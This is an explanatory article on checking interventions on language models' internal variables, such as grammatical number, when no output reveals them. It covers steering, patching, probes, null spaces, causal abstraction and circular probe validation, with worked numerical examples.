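# How to check an intervention on a model's internal variable when no output reveals it

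## Changing a hidden variable inside a model, and why the output may not show it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word that might come next. It computes a very large number of intermediate values along the way. Researchers can sometimes tell what a group of these values represents, such as whether a noun is singular, which country a question is about, or which squares of a game board hold a piece. The study of these internals is called interpretability. One of its main tools is intervention, in which a researcher changes some of the values while the model runs and observes what follows. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, compare the shift from studying outputs to studying internals with psychology's shift in the 1960s from behaviorism to mental representations.

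An intervention usually has a specific aim, such as making the model represent a noun as plural without changing anything else. The noun's number is a hidden variable, meaning a quantity that researchers think the model represents but that its output does not state directly. Some hidden variables have a behavioral readout, an output that differs reliably with the variable's value, so researchers can check that output to see whether the variable changed. When no readout is available, it can be hard to tell whether the intervention achieved its aim.

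### Activations and the ways to change them

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each layer and each position in the text, the network computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called the activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how the layers share one channel, the residual stream, with each layer computing something from the current activation and adding the result back in. Part of each layer, called attention, brings in information from other positions, or only from earlier ones if the model reads from left to right. The rest of the layer works on information already at the position.

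Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the operations. Suppose that at the word "boy" some layer holds the activation (−1, −0.5, 2), and that grammatical number lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), with positive values for plural and negative for singular. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results gives the activation's projection onto that direction, −0.6 − 0.4 + 0 = −1. The projection is negative, so the model represents the noun as singular. The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction and its strength to the projection onto that direction. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds for some concepts and fails for others.

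A probe is a classifier trained to predict a variable's value from activations. The simplest kind computes the sum just shown and outputs "plural" whenever the result is above zero.

Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activation while the model runs. Adding twice the number direction, (1.2, 1.6, 0), changes the activation at "boy" to (0.2, 1.1, 2). Its projection is now +1, so the probe's output is "plural", and the third entry is unchanged. To erase the variable instead of flipping it, a researcher can subtract the part of the original activation that lies along the direction, which leaves (−0.4, 0.3, 2), with a projection of zero.

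Activation patching takes the new value from another run. The researcher feeds the model a second text, "the boys with the keys", and records the activation at "boys", say (1.1, 0.8, 1.4), whose projection onto the number direction is 1.3. Whole-state patching replaces the entire vector at "boy" with this one. This changes the grammatical number, but it also changes the third entry from 2 to 1.4, along with whatever that entry represents. A narrower patch changes only the component along the number direction and yields (0.38, 1.34, 2).

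All of this assumes that the direction to use is already known. One way to find candidates is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its training penalizes both inaccurate reconstructions and the use of many directions at once. It might rewrite the activation at "boy" as 1 × (−0.6, −0.8, 0) + 0.5 × (−0.8, 0.6, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1), with every other entry in the dictionary at zero. Researchers then look at the texts on which each direction is active and label it based on their interpretation, which can be wrong. They might label the first direction "singular noun".

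### The boy with the keys

In English, a present-tense verb agrees in number with its subject, so the boy with the keys *locks* the door and the boys with the keys *lock* it. *Under the Hood* (2018) explains that to get this right, a model has to detect the subject's number, store it while processing other words, and work out which noun belongs to which verb. In the first example, "keys" makes the last step harder because it comes right before the verb and has the opposite number from the subject. Linguists call such a noun an attractor.

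Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, use sentences of this form with a blank in place of the verb. They edit BERT's activation at the blank to change whether it encodes the subject as singular or plural. BERT then fills in the blank, so they read the output at the same position where they intervened.

Suppose we flip the number at "boy" in a model that reads from left to right. The next word is "with", which is about as likely after "boys" as after "boy", and the following words, "the" and "keys", don't depend on how many boys there are either. Attention fetches the subject's number from the earlier position only at the verb, so the flip can show only there, as "lock" where the unaltered model would have produced "locks". A researcher who reads the full list of probabilities might get a hint right after the noun, where "is" or "are" could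 come next, but not after "the boy with the". Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, built a pure version of this situation by training a small transformer on template sentences with one subject, up to three attractors, a single verb slot at the end and no other cue to the subject's number.

### Three cases of a missing readout

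In the example, the flip shows up in the output only when the model reaches the verb, and only if the verb's form depends on the number of the subject. If the text had continued in the past tense, "the boy with the keys opened the door", the verb would have been the same for one boy or several, and the flip would not have changed the output. In such contexts, the change lies in the behavioral null space, the set of changes to an activation that leave the output the same.

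A model trained only to predict the next word can still compute things the next word does not need. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. Under "pre-caching", errors at later positions partly shape the computation at earlier ones during training, so the model learns to prepare information before it is useful. Under "breadcrumbs", the information that helps predict the next word also happens to help later. Grammatical number at "boy" could be either, since a verb sometimes directly follows the noun. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third explanation, which is that a transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position gets computed at others too. The paper's example, from the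 board game Othello, is a square whose contents do not affect which moves are legal next.

Researchers can look for a late effect directly. Rofin and colleagues run the model with and without the intervention and measure how far the two sets of predictions diverge at each following position. They then divide the total divergence at all later positions by the divergence at the very next one. A high ratio means that most of the effect comes late. Researchers can also supply a context in which the variable matters. *Future Lens* (2023) moves a single activation into an unrelated text and checks whether the words that were due in the original text appear there. Both procedures can detect an effect, but neither can identify which variable produced it.

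In the second case, a readout exists but is indirect, so different internal changes can produce the same word. If the intervention at "boy" changes "locks" to "lock", the model may now represent the subject "boy" as plural. It could just as well be treating "keys" as the subject, with the number of "boy" unchanged. Or the added vector may have raised the probability of plural verb forms later on without changing the representation of any noun.

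In the third case, researchers try many contexts and the output never differs. It is then unclear whether the intervention worked, and also whether the model uses the variable at all. Sharma and colleagues study this question with strings of nested brackets. In "([{}])", the depth, or number of open brackets, after each symbol is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. But the right type of closing bracket depends only on the type of the most recently opened bracket that is still unclosed. The model may therefore not need the depth to choose the type, even if a probe can read the depth from the activations.

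An unchanged output also does not prove that the model doesn't use the variable. Barez and colleagues point out that behavior can survive the removal of information because the model holds a second copy or reaches the same result by another path. In the boy sentence, for example, an intervention at "boy" in the tenth layer comes too late to alter what other positions have already taken from that word in the first nine. A finding that no context reveals the change also covers only the contexts that someone tried. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) makes the general point that a score from an intervention experiment holds only for a stated set of inputs and interventions, and changing either set changes the claim.

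### Other variables with the same problem

Changing an unspoken intermediate answer, like changing the subject's number, may not change the output. A model asked for the currency of the country whose capital is Lisbon may represent "Portugal" before answering "euro". If Portugal is changed to Spain, the answer is still "euro", but a question about the country's language would reveal the change. The output may also stay the same after a change to a final answer that a model has settled on partway through its written reasoning but not yet stated. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studies such answers.

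A model's output shows its confidence mostly indirectly. If steering makes the model write "perhaps" more often, the steering may have lowered its confidence in the answer, or made its writing more cautious without changing that confidence.

A third kind of variable is a concept that researchers inject and that the model has not mentioned. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) alters activations without changing the visible text, then asks the model about the alteration. The text doesn't reveal the injected concept, so unless the concept otherwise influences what the model writes, the model's answer may be the only readout.

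### Four claims that are easy to run together

"We made the model represent the subject as plural" sounds like one claim. It contains three, and the conclusion that researchers usually want to draw from it is a fourth:

- the activation changed;
- the intended variable took the intended value;
- the other variables stayed as they were;
- the model uses the variable.

An easy way to check whether the activation changed is to subtract the old vector from the new. This check is necessary because code can attach to the wrong layer or the wrong word. A sham run, identical to the real trial except that nothing is changed, shows whether rerunning the model makes a difference by itself. The plan for the steering experiment in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* also included a trial at the answer's own position, where steering should change the answer. If it failed to do so, the whole experiment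 would be uninterpretable.

Changing an activation can fail to change the intended variable. Suppose researchers derived the number direction from pairs such as "boy" and "boys". Most English plurals end in *s*, so the direction may track spelling, and adding it may give later layers no information about how many boys there are. Canby and colleagues use "completeness" for the degree to which an intervention gives the target variable its new value, and "selectivity" for how little it changes other variables. Patching in the whole state from "the girls with the keys" would presumably be complete for number but poor in selectivity, since it also changes gender.

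Whether the model uses the variable is a separate question. If it doesn't, even a complete and selective flip of the variable will change no output. An intervention can also have a large effect without changing its target, because a big enough disturbance at "boy" may disrupt the verb whether or not it changes number. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) therefore recommends weighing two explanations of any observed effect, one that includes only generic disturbance and differences in context, and one that adds an effect specific to the representation in question. Even when the evidence favors the second, the effect can be well established while the meaning of the representation remains open.

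So an unchanged verb could mean that the vector never reached the activation, that it reached it and missed the number, or that the number flipped and the model took its information from elsewhere. Canby and colleagues accordingly treat completeness and selectivity as things to establish before drawing conclusions about use. Since no one can inspect the value a model encodes directly, they estimate both with validation probes, which they train separately from the intervention. Other kinds of evidence bear on different claims:

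| Evidence | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|
| Activation before and after, with a sham run | The activation changed |
| Validation probe | The target took its value; the other variables that someone also probed stayed put |
| Success of a patch that researchers fitted to the output | Something at that site can drive the output; whether it is the intended variable remains open |
| Artificial system with known variables | Target value, selectivity and use, all for that system |
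| Language model with a planted behavior | Use, and target value as far as the training fixed the variable along with the behavior |
| Predicted consequences elsewhere | Target value and use together; selectivity where the prediction also says what should stay the same |
| The model's own report | The change reached the report; target value only if the report depends on the variable itself |

Researchers can test a method on artificial systems or on behaviors they have planted in a model, because they already know the right answer. To trust the method on an ordinary model, where nobody knows the answer, they must also assume that it works the same way there.

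## Why outputs alone cannot say which internal change was made

If an intervention at "boy" changes the model's output from "locks" to "lock", many other changes to the same activation would have done so too, including some that leave the subject's number unchanged. Linear algebra shows how this can happen.

### Different changes with the same effect

A language model scores every possible next word and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose a researcher adds a vector *v* to the activation at "boy" and looks at the scores of "lock" and "locks" when the model reaches the verb. If *v* is small, the network is approximately linear near the current activation, so the scores change by approximately *Jv*. *J* is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that give the rate at which each score changes with each entry of the activation.

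With two scores and three activation entries, *J* might be:

| Score | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lock" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "locks" | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The steering vector from the earlier example, *v* = (1.2, 1.6, 0), raises the score of "lock" by 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 and lowers the score of "locks" by 2. The vector *u* = (1, −2, 0) changes the first score by 1 − 1 = 0 and the second by −1 + 1 = 0, so *Ju* = 0. For any number *c*, *J*(*v* + *cu*) = *Jv* + *cJu* = *Jv*, so steering with *v* + *cu* has the same effect on both scores as steering with *v*. The vectors that *J* sends to zero make up its null space.

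These vectors can change the hidden variable by very different amounts. Adding *v* raises the projection onto the number direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0), from −1 (singular) to +1 (plural). Adding *v* + *u* = (2.2, −0.4, 0) raises it by only 1, to zero, which erases the variable. Adding *v* + 2*u* = (3.2, −2.4, 0) changes it by 1.92 − 1.92 = 0, which leaves it at −1, so a probe would still output "singular". All three additions raise "lock" by 2 and lower "locks" by 2.

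Probabilities reveal even less than scores about an internal change, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The vector (0, 0, 1) raises both scores by 0.5, which leaves the relative probabilities of the two words unchanged.

The dimension of the null space is the number of activation entries minus the rank of *J* (its number of linearly independent rows). With three entries and two rows, there must be at least one null direction. A real model has tens of thousands of scores and only a few thousand activation entries, so the number of rows doesn't guarantee a null direction. The argument then works only if the rank of *J* is less than the number of activation entries.

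Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) state this argument as a formal result in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. If the rank of *J* is less than the number of entries in a steering vector, then infinitely many vectors pointing in different directions have the same effect as that vector, to first order.

The result is local because the error of the approximation grows with the square of the steering strength in a smooth network, and a long enough vector can activate a silent neuron. *J* also differs from prompt to prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent if they give the same outputs on every prompt, which requires a single *u* that is null for all prompts. *J* can have low rank on every prompt without such a *u* existing.

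### Steering vectors in two language models

To see whether real models behave this way, Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at their middle layers for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait they wrote 50 pairs of prompts, one high in the trait and one low, and used the average difference between the paired activations as the steering vector *v*. Classifiers then scored the generated texts for the trait from 0 to 1. To compare two ways of steering, Venkatesh and Kurapath used Cohen's d, which is the difference between the average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation. They treated the two as equivalent when d was below 0.2.

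In the main test, they steered on 100 new prompts with the sum of *v* and a random vector at right angles to it. Over ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. In a larger test with 50 random vectors per trait, the average d for each trait ranged from 0.08 to 0.29. The averages for sentiment in both models and politeness in Llama were above the threshold.

But the sum still contains all of *v*. Even if *v* were the only direction in the model that controlled formality, adding a random vector to it would probably change the formality scores very little. The test therefore can't show whether *v* is the only such direction or one of many. It is more informative about selectivity, since it suggests that a steering vector could carry something unrelated to the trait that the trait score doesn't reflect.

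The random additions were not in the null space of *J* either. In a separate test, Venkatesh and Kurapath gave the random addition the same length as *v* and measured how far it moved the next-word scores. Depending on the model and the trait, it moved them 54% to 105% as far as *v* had. A vector in the null space would hardly have moved them.

They put more weight on a comparison with replacing *v* by a random vector of the same length. The addition moved the scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as the replacement did. However, the random vector is nearly at a right angle to *v*, so replacing *v* moves the activation about √2 times as far as the addition does. A network equally sensitive in every direction would therefore give a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71. The five ratios for Qwen lie between 0.67 and 0.73, so they are no evidence of a large null space. Llama's are lower, at 0.47 to 0.68,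 as expected if Llama responds more strongly to *v* than to a random direction.

The estimate of the null space's size is also indirect. Venkatesh and Kurapath counted the directions along which activations vary noticeably across 200 prompts. They found 57 to 63 of 4,096 in Llama and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen, and treated the rest as inert. But pushing an activation along a direction in which it hardly varies may still change the output. They acknowledge that they did not verify that these low-variation directions match the null space.

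Another test extracted a second vector from the activations for the same prompts, using the direction along which they vary most (the first principal component). The cosine between this vector and *v* ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, where 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions. But the trait scores under the two vectors differed by a d of at most about 0.25. For sentiment in Llama, where the cosine was −0.54, d was only 0.19.

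Equal sentiment scores don't show that two steering vectors are interchangeable, because two vectors that have no effect on sentiment would also produce equal scores. To show interchangeability, the scores under each vector would have to differ greatly from the scores without steering and only slightly from each other. The published comparison gives only the small difference between the two vectors. It would be surprising if both vectors made a text more positive while pointing in partly opposite directions, but the negative sign means little because a principal component describes a line and its sign is arbitrary.

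One result is evidence against this. When Venkatesh and Kurapath evaluated on the same kind of prompts that had supplied the vector, the random addition changed the truthfulness and agreeableness scores by a d of about 0.7. They attribute this to higher variance in the classifiers for these traits. But d is calculated by dividing by the standard deviation, so higher variance should tend to make it smaller.

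The experiments therefore support a narrower conclusion than the formal result. A trait score reduces a whole text to one number, which can stay nearly the same even when the next-word scores change a lot. A researcher who judges an intervention by this score has little basis for saying which direction caused the effect.

### Null in some contexts, visible in others

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines a behavioral null space precisely without using derivatives. Let ψ be everything the network computes after the intervention, and let *X* be a set of activations. A change *v* belongs to the null space of ψ over *X* if ψ(*x* + *v*) = ψ(*x*) for every *x* in *X*. This definition covers changes of any size. The null space depends on *X*, and adding activations to *X* can only shrink it or leave it the same.

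Whether a change is null can also depend on the text that follows. Grant and colleagues call a change dormant if it is null in every context of a smaller set, such as those someone tested, but not in every context of a larger set.

In a model that reads from left to right, the activation at "boy" is the same whatever follows, but its effects depend on the later text. Suppose the text continues "the boy with the keys hurt", so that the next word could be "himself" or "themselves". The row of *J* for "themselves" might be (1, 1, 0) and the row for "himself" (−1, −1, 0). Adding the vector *u* = (1, −2, 0) then lowers the score of "themselves" by 1 and raises that of "himself" by 1. Because *u* had no effect on the scores of "lock" and "locks", it is dormant relative to the sentence with the verb. In this small example, the two contexts together are enough to identify the change, because no vector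 other than zero leaves all four scores unchanged.

Grant and colleagues treat dormant changes mainly as a danger, because an intervention that looks harmless may cause unexpected behavior elsewhere, as it does in a small network they built. But by the same definition, successfully flipping the subject's number is also a dormant change when the tested sentence is in the past tense. A dormant change can therefore be either the intended one or an unnoticed side effect.

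Testing more contexts helps, but no finite number of them can rule out a dormant change. Suppose moving the activation along *u* has no effect on the output in a thousand contexts. A second network could be identical except for one extra neuron, which fires only if the activation has moved along *u* and a particular untested phrase appears later in the text. In that network *u* is dormant, while in the first it may be null everywhere. Because both networks give the same outputs in all thousand contexts, with and without the move along *u*, a researcher cannot determine from those outputs which network is being tested.

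Random sampling supports a weaker claim. If a researcher draws 3,000 contexts at random and none shows an effect, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 contexts of that kind would show one. This limit doesn't apply to other kinds of text, and an effect that depends on one rare phrase could easily occur less often than that.

The weights can sometimes give a stronger guarantee. If the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix *W* and *Wu* = 0, then *u* does not change the product in any context. In a transformer, however, every later layer takes its input from the residual stream, so *u* would have to have no effect at each of them.

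### Matching any algorithm to any network

Researchers rarely base a claim on one vector and one word. Causal abstraction, for example, compares a network with a stated algorithm under thousands of interventions. One such algorithm might find whether the subject is singular or plural, then choose the matching verb form. If we run it on "the boy with the keys" but replace "singular" with the "plural" it finds in "the girls with the keys", it outputs "lock" instead of "locks". If the network implements this algorithm, making the corresponding swap inside the network should always have the same result.

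To make the swap, researchers need an alignment map, an invertible function φ that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. They assign some of these coordinates to the variable, copy those coordinates' values from one run into the other, and apply the inverse of φ to recover an ordinary activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns φ, usually as a rotation, by adjusting it to make the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. The standard measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new swaps after which the two outputs agree.

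Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if φ can be any invertible function. Any algorithm then matches any network perfectly, provided that:

- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text;
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it;
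- the network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer;
- the network solves the task when nobody intervenes.

Under the last condition, "any algorithm" covers only algorithms that give the same outputs as the network on ordinary inputs. Some of these are absurd. For example, an algorithm could store the first letter of the subject and choose the wrong verb form whenever the stored letter differs from the one in the text. In an ordinary sentence the two letters always match, so the algorithm always gets the verb right. No one believes that a language model works this way, but the theorem applies to this algorithm too.

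The proof uses φ as a lookup table. There are countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers, so φ can give each input's activation a unique value in every coordinate, and any one coordinate is enough to identify the input. After a swap, the copied coordinate identifies "the girls with the keys" and the rest identify "the boy with the keys". No ordinary run produces this mixture, so the proof can define the inverse of φ to map it to an activation that makes the network produce the output the algorithm requires, which means that the algorithm is computed entirely inside φ.

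Such a map exists, but it may not be learnable from data, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of increasing flexibility. One of their networks received four short vectors and had to judge whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" had the same truth value. With rotations, accuracy for these two equalities dropped substantially at the network's third layer, but with nonlinear maps the drop disappeared. Such a drop would normally be taken to mean that the variables are harder to find at that layer. On a network with random weights, the most flexible map still exceeded 80% accuracy.

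The other main task used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. For example, a text introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", and the model should continue with "Juana". The hidden variable was whether the giver was named first or second. Only the two larger models learn this task, but nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of all four sizes. With rotations, accuracy on the largest model rose as the model got better at the task and came close to 100% only once training was complete.

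The maps did not always succeed. For an algorithm that stores the whole first vector in the equality task, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. A nonlinear map could fit 1,000 training examples of this algorithm with more than 99% accuracy, but it could not fit 1.28 million. The lookup table in the proof may therefore be too complicated to learn in practice.

Sutter and colleagues also tested the largest Pythia model on sentences with names that were not used to train the map. The nonlinear map now failed on the untrained model but remained perfect on the trained one, where a rotation still did reasonably well. Testing with new names and comparing against an untrained network can therefore expose at least some maps that have only memorized their examples.

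### What linear maps restore

A rotation that fits the ordinary activations also determines what happens to the mixtures, so it cannot serve as a lookup table. Restricting φ to rotations makes the test informative again, with results that differ between layers and between trained and untrained networks. But researchers must then assume that the model encodes the variable linearly, and an experiment that relies on this assumption cannot check it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that realizes a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks can do so. Researchers mostly search with linear maps, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist.

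Linear maps can also connect things that a model keeps apart. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained maps for a rule that gives masculine subjects singular verbs and feminine subjects plural verbs, which no competent English model follows. A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose one coordinate, *g*, is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the model never uses it to choose a verb. Another coordinate, *n*, is −1 for both nouns, and the model chooses a plural verb if *n* is positive.

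We can also define new coordinates, *a* = *g* + *n* and *b* = *g*, and treat *a* as the variable. The values of (*a*, *b*) are (−2, −1) for "man" and (0, 1) for "woman". Copying *a* from the "woman" run into the "man" run gives (0, −1). In the original coordinates, *g* is still −1, but *n* = *a* − *b* = +1, so the verb becomes plural. The patch has turned a difference in gender into a difference in number, which the model's own computation never does.

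In the language model Pythia-1b, a strong effect of this kind came from a map slightly more flexible than a rotation, which could also apply any invertible linear transformation to just two coordinates. *Parasite Features* also proves that such linear maps exist whenever one direction separates the two kinds of input cleanly enough and another controls the output. Such rotations also exist, under stricter conditions.

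This affects more than rules that nobody believes in. The same kind of map also appeared to find a variable that researchers had seriously proposed, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Llama-3.1-8B gets 99.1% of these sums right. Swapping the learned coordinate changed the tens digit as expected from the carrying algorithm, but when the team removed both learned dimensions, the model still got 98.8% right. So the patch can control the answer without the model needing those dimensions for addition. The team calls this strong evidence but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

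They also mapped how the output changed across the two learned dimensions. For the carried one and the gender rule, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output. For ordinary number agreement, the two directions were not at right angles, and singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

### Assumptions that could make a variable identifiable

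A variable is identifiable if every account that fits the observations agrees on it, apart from differences in notation. Outputs alone do not make a variable identifiable, so we also need assumptions that restrict which accounts are allowed. One such assumption is that the model encodes the variable linearly, and it is more restrictive if the encoding may use only a few dimensions.

Another option is to accept only interventions that leave the activation looking like one the model produces by itself. This might exclude *v* + 2*u*, which takes the activation at "boy" to (2.2, −2.9, 2), if no ordinary noun has an activation near that. Grant and colleagues suggest penalizing unnatural activations when training the map, but note that this reduces the risk of misleading effects without eliminating it. Requiring natural activations would not reliably catch the gender rule, because the patched activation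 can be a normal one for some other sentence.

Another kind of assumption is statistical: the hidden variables that generate the data are independent of each other. Under certain conditions, the data then determine these variables almost completely. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) considers variables that each occupy a block of several coordinates. Under the independence assumptions of a method called independent subspace analysis, two researchers who analyze the same data should find the same blocks, though they may list them in a different order and use different coordinates inside each one.

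Zaghw and colleagues proved that these remaining differences do no harm as long as researchers intervene on whole blocks and keep track of which block belongs to which concept. There is no such guarantee when an analysis mixes blocks. For example, an analysis of two yes-or-no variables, *x* and *y*, might recover *y* and a new variable, "*x* differs from *y*". Setting this new variable to "no" makes *x* equal to *y* rather than setting *x* to a fixed value.

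The variables in a language model may not meet such conditions. Grammatical number and gender are not independent in English pronouns, for example, because the singular "he" and "she" mark gender and the plural "they" does not. Venkatesh and Kurapath mention independence, sparsity and stability across different kinds of text as constraints that might make steering vectors identifiable, but they tested none of them. Even where the theory applies, it does not show which variable each block holds, so a researcher looking for the number of the subject still needs examples in which that number is known.

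## Measuring the change with a separate probe, and when that check is circular

Because the model's output can't show whether the subject's number changed, researchers often check the activation itself. They train a probe on sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural, then apply it to the activation before and after the intervention. If the probe's output switches from "singular" to "plural", they take this as evidence that the intervention worked. The strength of this evidence depends on how the probe relates to the intervention, and in the worst case the switch is guaranteed before anyone runs the model.

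### Scoring an intervention with its own probe

A linear probe with weight vector *w* and constant *b* gives an activation *h* the score *w*·*h* + *b*, where *w*·*h* is the sum of the entry-by-entry products and a positive score means "plural". The score rises fastest along *w*, so researchers often use *w* as the steering direction. Steering by *a* units adds *a* times *w*/|*w*|, where |*w*| is the length of *w*. The new score is

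*w*·(*h* + *aw*/|*w*|) + *b* = (*w*·*h* + *b*) + *a*|*w*|,

because *w*·*w* is the square of |*w*|.

Steering raises the score by *a*|*w*|, regardless of *h* or anything else about the model. If *w* has length 2, steering by 2 units raises the score by 4. A score of −2, which a logistic probe converts to a 12% probability of "plural", becomes +2, or 88%. The same would happen if the researcher had trained the probe on randomly shuffled labels, or on a network with random weights. This is the simplest case of circular validation, in which a check succeeds because of how the researcher built the intervention, whether or not the intervention changed the variable.

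For another probe with weights *u*, the rise is *a*(*u*·*w*)/|*w*| = *a*|*u*| cos θ, where θ is the angle between *u* and *w*. If *u* also has length 2 and the initial score is again −2, steering by 2 units along *w* has these effects:

| Cosine between the probes | Rise in score | New score | Probability of "plural" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
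| 0.1 | 0.4 | −1.6 | 17% |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 12% |

Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, which would move the other probe's score by only 0.06. A large rise in that score is therefore not guaranteed, unlike the rise of *a*|*w*|. But once both probes exist, anyone can calculate the rise without running the model. A large rise shows that two training procedures found similar directions, which is some evidence that the direction is not an artifact of one procedure.

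The result also depends on the steering strength. At a cosine of 0.1, steering by 20 units produces the full rise of 4, so any probe with a positive cosine will output "plural" if the researcher steers hard enough. A switch in the probe's output means little unless the researcher also reports the strength and how the probe responds to random vectors of the same length.

### Completeness and selectivity in BERT

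Canby and colleagues designed their validation probes to avoid self-scoring. A validation probe gives a probability for each value of a variable. The researchers compare these probabilities with an ideal distribution using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences.

For a flip to plural, the ideal is a probability of 1 for "plural", and completeness is 1 minus the distance from that ideal. If the probe gives 90% for "plural" and 10% for "singular", the distance is 0.1 and completeness is 0.9. For an erasure, the ideal is an equal probability for each of the *k* possible values. The distance from this ideal is at most (*k* − 1)/*k*, so completeness is defined as 1 minus *k*/(*k* − 1) times the distance, which lets it range from 0 to 1. If the probe gives the same 90% and 10% after an attempted erasure, the distance is 0.4 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4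 = 0.2.

Selectivity uses a probe for a variable that should stay the same, such as the grammatical number of "keys". It equals 1 − d/m, where d is the distance between the probe's outputs before and after the intervention, and m is the largest distance possible from the original output. If the probe's probability that "keys" is plural falls from 80% to 60%, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness (*C*) and selectivity (*S*), 2*CS*/(*C* + *S*), which is 0.82 for a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.75. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity and almost no completeness, so the ordinary average of its two scores would be about 0.5, but their harmonic mean is close to zero.

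Canby and colleagues used 40% of their Wikipedia sentences to train the validation probes, another 40% to train the probes behind the interventions, and the remaining 20% for testing. In the test set, the noun right before the verb, if it is not the subject, is plural in about 14% of sentences with a singular subject and 29% of those with a plural one. A probe for the subject's number could therefore rely partly on the other noun. To prevent this, they dropped sentences from the validation probes' training data until the two nouns' grammatical numbers were independent. They left the correlation in the data for the interventions, since researchers can't always remove it in practice.

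At BERT's final layer, the validation probes predicted the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy and the other noun's with 88.4%. The interventions had the following scores, each at the strength that gave the highest reliability:

| Method | How it works | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear flip | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Gradient-based flip | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
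| AutoAttack | Gradient-based flip | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Gradient-based flip | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

In layers 1 to 9, the gradient-based methods were the most reliable, and AlterRep led only in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in its earlier layers.

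BERT is an early, small transformer. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. The paper's method, HDMI, intervenes without a probe. It moves the activation in the direction that most increases the score of "lock" minus the score of "locks". On sentences from the same Wikipedia collection, HDMI's reliability was 0.87 for Llama and 0.89 for Pythia, compared with 0.77 and 0.49 for AlterRep. Neither FGSM nor PGD exceeded 0.61.

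HDMI is little help when a readout is missing, because it needs a pair of next words that express the variable. Khorasani and colleagues also intervened at the final layer, where the activation is used only to score the next word, so the scores of the two verb forms already show the effect. They also tested other grammatical patterns, measuring selectivity by whether a probe could still identify the most recent preposition. For one pattern, all four methods had a selectivity of exactly 1 in both models, which would also happen if the preposition hardly varied in those sentences.

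### Why separate training data is not enough

Two probes trained on different sentences can still make the same mistake. Suppose a model represents grammatical number and spelling along perpendicular unit vectors *n* and *p*. If every plural noun in the data ends in *s*, two probes trained on separate halves may both learn the weights 0.6*n* + 0.8*p*. Steering by 2 units along *p* then raises both probes' scores by 1.6 without changing the number component. Testing the probes on words like "children" and "bus" would reveal the mistake.

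The final-layer results may contain a confound of this kind. BERT prefers the correct verb form in 98.6% of the test sentences, so a probe at the verb's position could predict the subject's number very well just by detecting which form BERT favors. Any edit that favors "lock", as HDMI's edits are built to do, would then look complete even if the model still represented the boy as singular. Selecting sentences can't remove this correlation in the present tense, because grammar ties the verb form to the subject's number. A validation probe trained on past-tense sentences would not have this shortcut.

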